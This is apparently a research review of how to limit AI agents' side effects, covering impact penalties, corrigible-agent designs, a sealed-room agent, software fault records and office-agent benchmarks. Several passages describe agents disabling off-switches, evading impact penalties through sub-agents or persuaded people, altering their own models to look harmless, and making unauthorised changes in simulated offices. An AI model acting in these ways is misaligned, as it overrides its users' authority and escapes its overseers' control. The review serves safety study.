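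Relative reachability penalizes the downward push more than the sideways push. From the start, the agent can reach 48 arrangements of itself and the box, counting the starting one and treating the goal as an ordinary square. After the downward push, only 8 of these remain reachable, so the penalty is 40/48, or about 0.83. After the sideways push, 37 remain reachable, so the penalty is 11/48, or about 0.23. The agent can reverse its other moves, so they carry no penalty.

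In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the goal is worth 50 points and each move subtracts 1. With the stepwise baseline, the short route scores 46 − 0.83β and the long one 44 − 0.23β, so the agent takes the longer, safer route if β is above about 3.3. If β is above 192, both routes score less than zero and the agent does best by standing still. With the unreachability penalty, the scores are 46 − β and 44 − β, so the short route scores higher for every β.

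Attainable utility preservation, Turner and colleagues' measure, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. For each auxiliary goal i, let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward an agent could collect from that goal after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

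R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where λ is the weight and SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). If one auxiliary goal is to have the box in the far-right square of the puzzle, the downward push reduces its attainable value to zero. The sideways push brings the box closer to that square and so raises the value. The agent pays a little for this too, because the formula counts gains as well as losses.

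Turner and colleagues count gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that its operators turn off, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize this. Their measure would also penalize an agent for acquiring the password to another system, which would let it do more, or for giving up its own mailbox. It would not penalize an agent for having a payment card from the start, until the agent used the card in a way that changed its options. The formula therefore keeps an agent's abilities roughly constant, even if they were large to begin with.

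### Results on small boards

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 games on each board and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the best behaviour and 0 the behaviour they wanted to prevent. On the box puzzle, relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1, while unreachability scored 0 with every baseline. Only the stepwise baseline avoided both the sushi and the vase problems with every measure they tried.

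Some penalties made an agent score lower than it did with no penalty. On the sushi board, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, but one using relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0. On the vase board, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98, but the score fell to 0 when Krakovna and colleagues combined the inaction baseline with a version of relative reachability that also penalises slow routes.

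The researchers chose β separately for each board and penalty, trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's full preferences, which the agent could not see. They also gave the agent a perfect simulator of what would happen if it did nothing. The experiments therefore test whether a formula can produce good behaviour after careful tuning, not whether a designer could find the right settings for an agent with access to real email.

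Turner and colleagues tested agents on five boards, with hazards such as a crate that the agent can wedge in a corner, a person pacing across its path and an off-switch. The agent got 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points for causing the side effect, but it could not see this penalty. Attainable utility preservation passed all five boards when the agent could plan ahead with an accurate model. An ordinary learning agent failed three. An older form of relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline, failed the vase and off-switch boards. A version of attainable utility preservation without a planning model also failed the off-switch board, because comparing single steps missed most of the delayed effect.

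Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but five were enough on the crate board, even though none was designed to protect the crate. They argue that most goals depend on the same options, so an action that ruins the agent's chances of achieving one goal is likely to ruin its chances of achieving others. This is plausible on a small board, where a random goal assigns a value to every possible position. It is less clear that a handful of random goals for an office agent would depend on whether a client has to rebook a train.

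Setting the weight λ above 1 also stopped the agent from finishing any task that ended the game, because ending the game removed every auxiliary goal and left a negative net reward of 1 − λ.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a much harder test in *SafeLife 1.0*. Its boards follow Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent must create or remove certain patterns. Nearby green patterns are fragile and have no effect on its reward, and some boards have sources that keep producing yellow patterns at random.

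The agents learned with a standard algorithm and a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Wainwright and Eckersley then ran each of 100 test levels ten times. For the pattern-removal task, the averages were:

| Board | Penalty weight | Task performance | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | none present |
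| Static | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | none present |
| Static | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | none present |
| Random | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Random | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Random | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On the static boards, a penalty weight of 1 reduced damage by about 30% and performance by about 8%, which may be a reasonable trade-off. On the random boards, a weight of 0.5 made the agent disturb yellow patterns about ten times as much. Without a penalty, the agent had hardly touched them, since its score of about 0.1 is just noise. The penalised agent destroyed new yellow cells to bring the board closer to its starting state, which is the sushi problem on a larger scale. In a third task, where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

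Wainwright and Eckersley did not expect this penalty to do well on changing boards. They chose it partly because it needs no simulator, whereas relative reachability and attainable utility preservation still needed more research before anyone could apply them to environments this large. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended attainable utility preservation to more complex environments in 2020, according to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021).

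### What the better measures still miss

The stepwise baseline stops an agent from undoing its task, but it also removes the incentive to clean up. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterward does not reduce the penalty. Similarly, a dinner agent that had emailed guests the wrong date would not reduce its penalty by sending a correction, and under attainable utility preservation the correction could itself be penalized as a new change.

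Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. An office agent has milder versions of this problem. If it has cancelled the old booking but not yet made the new one, doing nothing leaves twenty people without a dinner.

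Measuring the size of a change does not show whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Raising the penalty per kilogram eventually makes the AI shut the plant down, and lowering it does not remove the preference for toxic waste. The designer could penalize toxic waste more heavily, but would have to foresee the problem first.

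Choosing the weight is difficult even with a good measure. The usual advice is to start with a very high weight, so that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent completes its task. In the box puzzle this works because every weight between about 3.3 and 192 gives the right behaviour. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range can be very narrow, and Lindner and colleagues add that lowering the weight in fixed steps might take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In a chaotic environment there may be no useful range, because every ordinary action changes a great deal.

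Other agents make it harder to say who caused a change. Arbital describes a case, first noticed by Armstrong, in which two AIs share a task and either would finish it if the other stopped. Each calculates that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so each assigns itself almost no impact, however large their joint effect. An agent could also create a sub-agent that it does not control. Naiff and Goel explain that a measure which penalises gains in the agent's own abilities can miss those of the sub-agent. Persuading a person to do the work has a similar effect. An agent with email can do both, so this loophole is more serious for an office agent than for one on a board with a crate.

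The most important objection for unforeseen consequences is that an impact measure scores only the changes that the agent's model, or a simulator, predicts. If the dinner agent has no information about the outside client on the invitation, its penalty for notifying the client is zero. Naiff and Goel also worry that an agent might gain by altering its own model so that its plans appear to have little impact. They found little research on either problem.

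Naiff and Goel suggest training language models on human ratings of impact, perhaps with a separate classifier, so that nobody has to write a formula for impact. This could teach an agent that deleting a shared folder is worse than renaming a file, but it would not teach the agent who relies on the folder. They also acknowledge that a model might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

### A recent proposal with approval built in

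*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, presented at a workshop in January 2026) uses attainable utility preservation as one part of a larger design. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having low impact, and doing its task. The objectives are weighted far enough apart that success at the task cannot compensate for violating any of the others.

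The low-impact objective allows for an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world and has only probabilities. Let b′ be its beliefs after acting and b_∅ the beliefs it would have if it did nothing for one step. With k auxiliary scores u_i, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

(1/k) Σ_i |E_{b_∅}[u_i] − E_{b′}[u_i]|,

where E is the expected value under those beliefs. One suggested score is the chance that someone else can still switch the agent off, and another records whether the agent's objectives are unchanged.

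Nayebi first proves that, in a single-round game, the agent's best policy is always to propose an action and wait for approval. The first objective directly rewards waiting, so the proof mainly shows that the other objectives cannot outweigh this reward. The design therefore relies on human approval for much of the protection that earlier proposals sought from the impact penalty. The benefit to people also depends on a vigilant human who shuts the agent down whenever its proposed action looks worse than stopping.

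The theorem for longer games is weaker than it first appears. It requires a safety margin for low impact that is smaller than that objective's weight but larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, where γ is the discount on each later round. The other conditions make that sum more than 4.5 times the weight for low impact, so γ must be below 0.1. This means the agent must value a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now. The bound on failure also contains a factor that grows with the number of rounds, and with γ below 0.1 this factor exceeds a billion after ten rounds. A calendar agent that takes ten steps would need an extremely small error for the bound to be useful.

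Nayebi offers theorems but no experiments, and says that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models. The framework assumes that nobody has tampered with the agent. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every hacked agent, whether the agent will ever violate the safety conditions, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Penalising influence

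Two other proposals come closer to limiting an agent's interfaces, because they concern what the agent could affect as well as what it does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests penalising an agent for getting into positions where it could easily cause side effects, even if those positions would be convenient. An agent with this penalty might avoid acquiring a payment card.

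"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers measuring an agent's influence by its empowerment, the largest amount of information that its actions could carry about its future observations. The paper notes that this measure is flawed because it captures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, not how much it can change them. For example, an agent has maximum empowerment if somebody writes down everything it does, even if nobody ever reads the notes.

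A penalty on empowerment can be larger for an agent that can do less harm. An agent that can only approve or block a single payment of a million euros has two options, so its empowerment is at most 1 bit. An agent that can pick any of 1,024 words for a clerk to write in a notebook has 10 bits, so its penalty would be ten times as large.

Turner and colleagues add that empowerment depends inappropriately on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later work on attainable utility preservation, objects instead that empowerment can jump when the designer arbitrarily changes the time horizon used to calculate it. The number of interfaces is also a poor guide to an agent's reach, but an operator with a list of them can remove the payment button without calculating empowerment.

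### The agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, limit the agent's connection to the world and its reward together. Their agent works with a human operator in a sealed room. The operator rewards it for things a program cannot easily judge, such as a promising research agenda. The room has one door, and pressing the button to open it ends the episode before the door moves. The agent then receives zero reward for any remaining steps. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses the same room and adds a time limit so that an episode cannot last forever.

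The agent maximises only the rewards of the current episode. While the door is closed, nothing it does can affect those rewards through the outside world. If the agent persuaded the operator to leave and buy it more computers, the episode would end before the operator could buy them, so the agent would gain nothing. It therefore has no reason to seek power outside the room, even if it can infer that the outside world exists.

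The argument assumes that the seal is perfect, that the episode ends before any information gets out, and that the agent does not care about later episodes. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter add a further assumption for their formal argument, because a sealed room alone does not guarantee that the agent will learn correctly what affects its reward. They conclude that the agent is "probably asymptotically unambitious", meaning unambitious with high probability in the long run. This does not guarantee safe behaviour in the early episodes.

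The theorem also does not show that the agent's output is harmless. The operator eventually leaves and may act on a research agenda with a dangerous mistake in it, which can cause harm even though the agent gained nothing from causing it. The theorem does not apply to an agent that needs live interfaces, either. The dinner agent earns its reward only if the restaurant accepts the new date, so its reward depends on events outside the room while it works. It could draft the email in the room and leave the operator to send it, which would make the operator its only channel to the world.

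### Effects or interfaces

An operator can enforce an interface limit without predicting anything. If the dinner agent has no payment card, it cannot make a wrong payment by card, even of a kind nobody has thought of. The limit needs no baseline or penalty weight, and it works the same way for an agent with a poor model of the world. This is a large advantage when the worry is unforeseen consequences, because an impact measure is weakest where prediction fails.

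An interface limit does not distinguish small changes from large ones made through the same channel. An agent that may edit the calendar can move one dinner or delete a year of meetings. Operators can write narrower rules, such as a cap on the number of edits, but they have to anticipate a kind of damage to write each one. An impact measure could distinguish moving the dinner from deleting the meetings without a separate rule, if the agent's model includes the people who use the calendar. It could also steer the agent toward the less damaging of two ways to do a task through the same interface, as in the box puzzle.

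The formal work gives only limited support to the idea that an agent has its own reason to limit its footprint. An impact penalty gives it such a reason, but only because a designer put the penalty into its reward. The best-tested measures also penalise changes in ability, not the number of channels in use. None of the experiments varied the number of interfaces, so they do not test the multiplying claim either.

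Impact measures seem more promising in a more modest role, flagging effects and actions for a person to review. Arbital suggests using one to rank a plan's largest effects for operators to review, and Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask a person. An office agent could send routine messages without review and save those with a high estimated impact as drafts. The estimate would sometimes be wrong, so the operator would still want a firm limit on the agent's payment card.

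## What fault records of engineered systems show

Software engineers have classified faults in real systems since at least the 1970s. Their records cover systems with far more interfaces than an office agent has. Basili and Shull (2005), in *Evolving Defect “Folklore”*, use the definitions of the IEEE, an engineering association. An error is a mistake in someone's thinking, a fault is the resulting defect in the software, and a failure occurs when the running software does not do what users require. Some faults never cause a failure.

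An interface fault is a defect in how two components fit together, rather than inside one of them. Suppose a calendar program writes 4 May as 05/04, and a restaurant's booking form reads 05/04 as 5 April. Each program works correctly alone, but the booking is made for about a month too early. If most faults were interface faults, connections would look like the main danger in a complex system, and the multiplying claim would look more plausible.

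### How common interface faults are

Perry and Evangelist attributed 68% of the faults in a large real-time system to interfaces, and extended the analysis in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults* (1987). In *Software Errors and Complexity* (1982), Basili and Perricone studied a medium-sized program for planning satellite missions and found that interface faults were also the largest class, at 39%.

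Basili and Shull later tested developers' common belief that the vast majority of defects are interface defects. They compared several sets of fault records and found that the answer depended heavily on how "interface fault" was defined. The table combines their figures with those for two large real-time systems.

| System | What counts as an interface fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator of computer designs | the fix changed more than one module | 6% |
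| Operating system | the fix changed more than one module | 15% |
| Requirements document for flight software | much the same | 15% |
| Satellite planning program | someone had to examine more than one module to find the fix | 39% |
| Four communication programs | much the same | 40% |
| Real-time system of over a million lines | the fault involves something outside the module that the module uses | 49% |
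| Perry and Evangelist's real-time system | the same | 68% |

The share is at least 24 percentage points higher under "had to examine" than under "had to change", although the systems also differ. A difference in definition could therefore explain most of the 29-point gap between 39% and 68%. But Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, attribute the same definition to both earlier studies and use it for their own 49%. If they are right, any difference must come from how researchers applied the definition or from the systems themselves.

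### One release of a very large system

Perry and Stieg's data show how much the definition leaves to judgment. They surveyed programmers at AT&T about one release of a distributed system written in C. Each release added or changed roughly 15–20% of the code. Whoever owned a fault report when it was closed received a questionnaire about it. For faults in design and coding, the programmer chose one of 22 fault types and answered questions about the fault's cause, how best to prevent it, and how hard it was to find and fix.

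Perry and Stieg decided which faults were interface faults after the questionnaire, which had not asked about this. They assigned six of the fault types to implementation and the other sixteen to interfaces. Some of the sixteen, such as poor error handling or failing to release memory, could easily occur inside one module. One concerns trouble with the program that managed changes to the source code.

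A stricter count might include only the types that plainly involve another part of the system: complicated interfaces (11.4% of faults), unexpected dependencies (8.0%), functions outside the module (3.6%), unknown interactions (0.7%) and broken communication rules (0.4%). These add up to 24%. A looser count could add badly structured code, which Perry and Stieg acknowledge may include some interface problems, and would reach 57%. The same answers can therefore give shares more than 30 percentage points apart. Differences in classification alone could explain the gap between the older studies, though nothing shows that they do.

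The comparison of effort is more informative than the share:

| | Interface faults | Implementation faults |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults | 49% | 51% |
| Share of effort to find them | 50% | 50% |
| Share of effort to fix them | 56% | 44% |

An interface fault therefore took about a third more effort to fix than an implementation fault, on average. Perry and Stieg estimated fixing effort from the time programmers reported, with weights of 1, 3, 15 and 30 for bands running from under a day to over 30 days. They weighted finding effort only from 1 to 4, so the row for finding effort is much rougher. On the stricter count, interface faults were 24% of the faults and took about 30% of the fixing effort. Results from older records are mixed. In those that Basili and Shull compared, interface faults took relatively little effort to fix in the simulator but more effort than other faults in the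 flight requirements.

Unexpected dependencies and unknown interactions, the kinds of fault closest to unforeseen consequences, together made up 8.7% of the faults. Missing or inadequate functions inside a module were almost three times as common, at 25%. Programmers could reproduce 78% of the faults from unexpected dependencies at will, but 38% took more than five days to fix, compared with 22% of all design and coding faults.

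Programmers returned about 68% of the questionnaires. Perry and Stieg discarded 6% of the responses because the programmers had little confidence in them. Nobody validated the answers, because they were voluntary and anonymous and management did not allow manual checks. Programmers were also recalling faults they had fixed one to nine months earlier.

The company tracked faults only during testing and after release. Programmers dealt informally with any faults they found while designing and coding. A fault inside one module is probably easier to catch at that stage than a mismatch with a module somebody else is still writing, so the records may overstate the share of interface faults.

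### Why people get interfaces wrong

Missing information seems to be a bigger problem at interfaces than ambiguous information. In Perry and Stieg's survey, 80% of the faults that programmers blamed on incomplete or omitted requirements were interface faults, compared with 45% of those they blamed on ambiguous requirements. Programmers preferred formal interface specifications as the way to prevent only about 11% of interface faults. For about 24%, they preferred to work through together how the parts of the application would interact.

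Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, found a similar pattern in the software of two spacecraft. She traced 87 safety-related errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo from the fault in the program to the human mistake, and then to the weakness in the development process. Engineers had found all of these errors during integration and system testing. In 52% of Voyager's cases and 47% of Galileo's, the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. The rest were interface faults, wrong limits and missing operations. The missing operations were often checks on whether incoming data were reasonable, and another researcher might have counted these missing checks as interface faults.

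The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between development teams and others, often systems engineers, rather than within a team. Most often, people had not adequately identified or understood the interfaces. Software developers also lacked documentation of how the hardware behaved. Lutz recommended concentrating on the interfaces between the software and the rest of the system, and encouraging teams to talk informally. She warned that a change that seems to concern one team frequently affects another later.

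*A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (1991) covers about 700 errors in four commercial measurement and control products. It identifies four main ways errors arose. Two were misunderstandings of hardware or software interface specifications, and the other two were misunderstandings of what the system or a module was supposed to do.

### From a share to a rate

Even if accurate, the share of faults that involve interfaces would not measure the risk of adding an interface. Suppose 490 of a program's 1,000 faults involve interfaces. That is 0.49 faults per interface if the program has 1,000 interfaces, but 0.049 if it has 10,000. Removing faults from inside the modules would also raise the interface share without making any interface more dangerous.

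The multiplying claim does make a prediction about shares. Suppose each of n modules has p internal faults on average, and each pair of modules has q interface faults. The ratio of interface faults to internal faults is then

q · n(n − 1)/2 ÷ pn = q(n − 1)/(2p),

so doubling the number of modules roughly doubles the ratio. If each module instead connects to a fixed number k of others, the ratio is qk/(2p), which does not depend on the size of the system.

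The two oldest figures seem to fit the first pattern. The ratio was 0.64 in the medium-sized satellite program and 2.1 in Perry and Evangelist's large system. But it was only 0.96 in Perry and Stieg's system of over a million lines. Three systems with uncertain classifications are not enough to settle the question, but comparing many systems under one definition could settle it.

### Do components with more connections fail more?

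In *Using Software Dependencies and Churn Metrics to Predict Field Failures*, Nagappan and Ball (2007) looked at failures after release, which are closer to what matters for an agent. They studied Windows Server 2003, an operating system with 28.3 million lines of code in 2,075 binaries, or compiled program files. Microsoft groups binaries into components, and components into 53 areas, such as Internet Explorer. One binary depends on another if it calls the other's functions or uses its data. They also measured churn, or how much code had changed since Windows 2000, and counted failures over six months.

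They report rank correlations, where 1 would mean that binaries with a higher value always had more failures, and 0 would mean no tendency either way:

| Measure | Correlation with failures |
|---|---|
| Dependencies within the same component | 0.40 |
| Dependencies within the same area | 0.38 |
| Dependencies on other components | 0.18 |
| Dependencies on other areas | 0.01 (not statistically significant) |
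| Three measures of churn | 0.59 to 0.65 |

The correlation between dependencies and failures falls with distance, whereas it should rise if distant connections were the most dangerous. Nagappan and Ball attribute the last dependency result to the small number of dependencies between areas. The amount of code change predicted failures better than any dependency measure.

The dependency measures also differ from a count of interfaces. Each divides a binary's total number of dependencies by one plus the number of distinct binaries it depends on. Spreading the same number of calls over more binaries therefore lowers the score: seven calls to one binary score 7/2, or 3.5, while seven calls split between two score 7/3, or about 2.3. The correlation of 0.40 shows that binaries tended to fail more when they made heavy use of each binary they depended on, which does not imply that binaries depending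 on more others failed more.

Nagappan and Ball also combined dependencies and churn to predict which binaries would fail. Among binaries held out for testing, their model identified 72–78% of those that failed. This is useful for deciding what to test, but it does not show how much dependencies improved the predictions over churn alone. The model did not use binary size as a predictor.

In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Dependency Neighborhoods and Failures* (2011), Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues asked whether a component is more likely to fail when its neighbours have certain characteristics. They compared Windows Vista with three versions of Eclipse, an open-source program for writing software. They first surveyed Microsoft developers, and 99 of the 109 who answered the question thought that depending on a component with many past failures increased the risk of failure.

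In Eclipse, failure-prone components tended to have neighbours with more past failures in almost every comparison, but the study found no such relationship in Vista. The two programs differed on other characteristics too. Failure-prone components tended to depend on components with simpler code in Vista, but on components with more complex code in two versions of Eclipse.

Zimmermann and colleagues report only the direction of each statistically significant difference, so the size of the effects is unknown. They included the neighbours' size as a characteristic but did not control for the component's own size. Their study therefore cannot show that connections to particular neighbours caused the failures.

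Two earlier results that they cite are more useful for judging whether the number of connections matters. Shin and colleagues started with a fault-prediction model that used other properties of the code and its history. Adding information about which code calls which improved its accuracy by only 0.6%. Schröter, Zimmermann and Zeller found that 71% of Eclipse components using compiler packages were failure-prone, compared with 14% of those using packages for the graphical interface. What a component connects to may predict failures better than how many connections it has, although components using compiler packages may fail more often simply because compiler work is harder.

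Nagappan and Ball mention another study, by von Mayrhauser and colleagues, in which the same relationships between components were fault-prone in release after release. If that is typical, a few pairs of components account for many of the faults while most pairs contribute very few, as Simon's idea of near-decomposability would suggest. An engineer could then remove a large part of the risk by repairing the connections between those few pairs.

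### The problem of size

A large component usually depends on more components than a small one, and it has more lines in which a programmer can make a mistake. Suppose every 1,000 lines of code contain one fault and ten dependencies. A component of 10,000 lines then has ten faults and a hundred dependencies. Across components of different sizes, dependencies and faults would be perfectly correlated, even if adding a dependency never caused a fault.

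Dividing faults by lines of code does not fully solve this. In Basili and Perricone's records, which Malaiya (2000), in *Module Size & Defect Density*, tabulates, larger modules had fewer faults per line:

| Largest module in the group (lines) | Number of modules | Faults per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 258 | 16 |
| 100 | 70 | 12.6 |
| 150 | 26 | 12.4 |
| 200 | 13 | 7.6 |
| 225 | 3 | 6.4 |

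An analyst would conclude that small components were worse by comparing faults per line, but might conclude the opposite by comparing faults per component.

Malaiya explains the pattern by supposing that each module has some faults simply because it is a module. For a module of s lines, the fault density is

D(s) = a/s + b + cs.

The a/s term is a fixed number of faults, a, divided by the module's number of lines, and the other terms cover faults from the instructions themselves. Density is lowest when s is √(a/c). Below that size, splitting code into smaller modules increases the total number of faults.

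If the fixed number a comes from fitting each module to the rest of the system, it would estimate how many faults a boundary adds. The effect would be additive, since each extra module would add the same number. But the table is weak evidence for this explanation. If every module had exactly one fault, a 50-line module would have 20 faults per 1,000 lines and a 200-line module would have 5, whatever caused the faults. The group of largest modules also contains only three modules. And in the operating system records that Basili and Shull compared, small and large modules had the same fault density.

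Boundaries between agents may still introduce errors. If an operator divides twenty interfaces among four agents, fewer pairs of interfaces can interact freely, but someone has to specify what the agents pass to one another, and the engineers in Lutz's study made many of their mistakes at that kind of boundary.

### When more interfaces go with fewer failures

Zimmermann and colleagues' study found that failure-prone components in all three versions of Eclipse tended to depend on components with fewer interfaces, which is evidence against the idea that interfaces are hazards. An interface here is a construct in the programming language Java that lists the functions a piece of code must provide, but not how it provides them. A programmer who relies on that list can ignore the code behind it, and the code's owner can change it without breaking anything that relies only on the list.

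This is a plausible reason for the result, but it remains tentative without an effect size or a control for size. The complexity of an interface may also matter. In Vista, failure-prone components tended to depend on components whose classes had more functions and closer ties to other classes. Zimmermann and colleagues infer that complicated interfaces increase the chance of failure more than complicated code behind them. If so, replacing one complicated interface with two simple ones could reduce risk.

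An interface can stop a fault from spreading only if bad data does not pass through it. Natella, Winter and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* (2018), tested this by inserting more than 10,000 faults into components of ten C and C++ programs. After each run, they compared the data at the component's interface with the data from a run without the fault. The fault had corrupted the data in 31.8% of runs. Many of the faults had no effect at all, and excluding them raised the figure to 55.6%.

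In 44% of the runs where a fault had an effect, no corrupted data reached the calling program. Some of those faults may have crashed the component instead, so 44% is the most that could have been contained. The corruption often came without an error message or any other signal. Many of the wrong values were also close to the correct ones, which would make them hard to catch with a simple check. For example, a price of 510 euros instead of 500 would pass most tests for unreasonable data.

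### From programs to agents

Programmers decide in advance which interfaces conventional software calls and under what conditions. Microsoft could therefore use an automated tool to map the dependencies among all 2,075 binaries before anyone installed the operating system. An agent chooses its calls during the task, so an operator can list the interfaces it is allowed to use but can't know in advance which of them it will call or in what order. The operator could calculate measures like Nagappan and Ball's only from logs after the task.

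Repairs also work differently for agents. Once a programmer corrects the date format in the calendar example, the two programs will agree on every later booking. An agent might read 05/04 correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday, with no faulty line of code to correct. But an agent might also notice that 5 April is already past and ask the manager, which a conventional program would do only if somebody had written that check.

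The findings about missing information probably apply best to AI agents. The interface faults Lutz studied arose between teams that worked on the same spacecraft and could have talked to one another. The people who build an office agent may never speak to the people who run the restaurant's website. The agent depends on the information in the site and its tool descriptions, and some tool descriptions are faulty. External interfaces could therefore cause more trouble than the internal ones in these records, though the records contain no direct comparison.

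The link between churn and failure may also apply to agents. The restaurant can redesign its booking form without notice. If change is as closely related to failure for agents as it was in Windows Server 2003, an operator might prevent more accidents by watching for changed interfaces than by removing stable ones. The relationship might also be weaker, because an agent can read a new form and adapt to it, which a conventional program usually cannot.

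Fault containment applies only partly to AI agents. A payment service that rejects impossible amounts will also reject them from an agent, but it will accept a valid payment to the wrong restaurant because the request breaks none of the interface's rules. A conventional program can make the same mistake, but only by following steps its programmers wrote. An agent can combine valid requests in a sequence no programmer considered, and Perrow's interactive complexity would then arise from the agent's choices as well as from the system's design.

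Most of these records count defects, many of which engineers found in a laboratory before they could harm anyone. An agent's side effects are changes in the world, and one defect may cause thousands of them or none. Fault records also cover far more accidents than attacks.

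## What controlled experiments on AI agents show

Few experiments give AI agents different tools for the same task and count the unwanted changes they make. Most research on agents' access concerns prompt injection, and tests of accidents usually keep the tools the same.

### Side effects without an attacker

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls a run a "harmful success" when a coding agent finishes a harmless task but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Users may overlook the damage because the task looks finished. The paper describes such accidents as less studied than prompt injection and harmful requests.

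*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents exceed their instructions on a benchmark of 201 simulated office tasks involving email, a calendar and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program checks the agent's log against that list. If the user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a series, for example, cancelling the whole series is unauthorised. The check does not measure harm, so a needless comment on an internal ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong client.

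Eleven models each tried every task once, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorised change. In about half of those runs, people outside the workspace could see the change. The rate of unauthorised changes was 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each completed about 88% of the tasks, but their rates were 7.5% and 23.9%, so a lower rate did not always mean a less useful agent.

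Many of the unauthorised changes came from 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two emails with that subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of runs. On the 156 clear tasks, the rate was 8.4%.

The paper reports that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. This includes every run on an ambiguous task, because those tasks have no goal to meet and the benchmark counts all runs on them as successes. On clear tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, while the paper's totals imply a figure of about 36% for failed runs. So on clear tasks, agents made most of their unauthorised changes in runs where they also got the task wrong, for instance by replying to the wrong email. Checking whether the task succeeded would catch more of these accidents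 than the paper's title suggests.

The tasks also differ in how the relevant records are connected. The table shows the share of runs with an unauthorised change. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures and the number of tasks of each kind.

| Relevant records | All tasks | Ambiguous tasks | Clear tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly isolated | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Linked to outside recipients | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
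| Part of a series, thread or group of tickets | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Spread across several tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

Agents made unauthorised changes about twice as often when the records formed a series or were spread across tools. The entire increase came from ambiguous requests, perhaps because the ambiguity is harder to notice among linked records. Among clear tasks, those spread across tools had the lowest rate. These results give the multiplying claim only limited support, also because every agent had the same tools in every task, so the comparison does not show the effect of adding an interface.

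*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 47 tasks in seven simulated apps and more than 300 tools. A run succeeds only if the agent makes every required change and no others. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 55% of the tasks, compared with 94% for three volunteers who used the same tools. Li and colleagues also divide the number of unwanted changes by the number of required ones, so an agent that had to make four changes and made one extra would score 0.25. They partly blame overconfidence, because agents often acted without first checking the state of the apps.

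### Changing only the number of tools

*ToolMATH* (2026) comes close to isolating the effect of the number of tools. It gives models maths problems with the tools needed to solve them, then repeats the test with five irrelevant tools added.

| Model | Accuracy, needed tools only | Accuracy, five tools added | Problems with a tool call, needed tools only | Problems with a tool call, five tools added |
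|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 65.6% | 67.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.2% | 99.0% | 5.4% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9% | 55.3% | 86.4% | 86.2% |

The extra tools barely affected accuracy. The results for GPT-5 and Gemini are weak evidence, because those models solved most of the problems without tools. Claude's result is more informative, because it used tools on about two thirds of the problems. But Gemini used tools on more than three times as many problems once irrelevant tools were available. An unnecessary calculation does no harm, but an agent that reacted the same way to extra office tools would interact more with the outside world while doing the same task.

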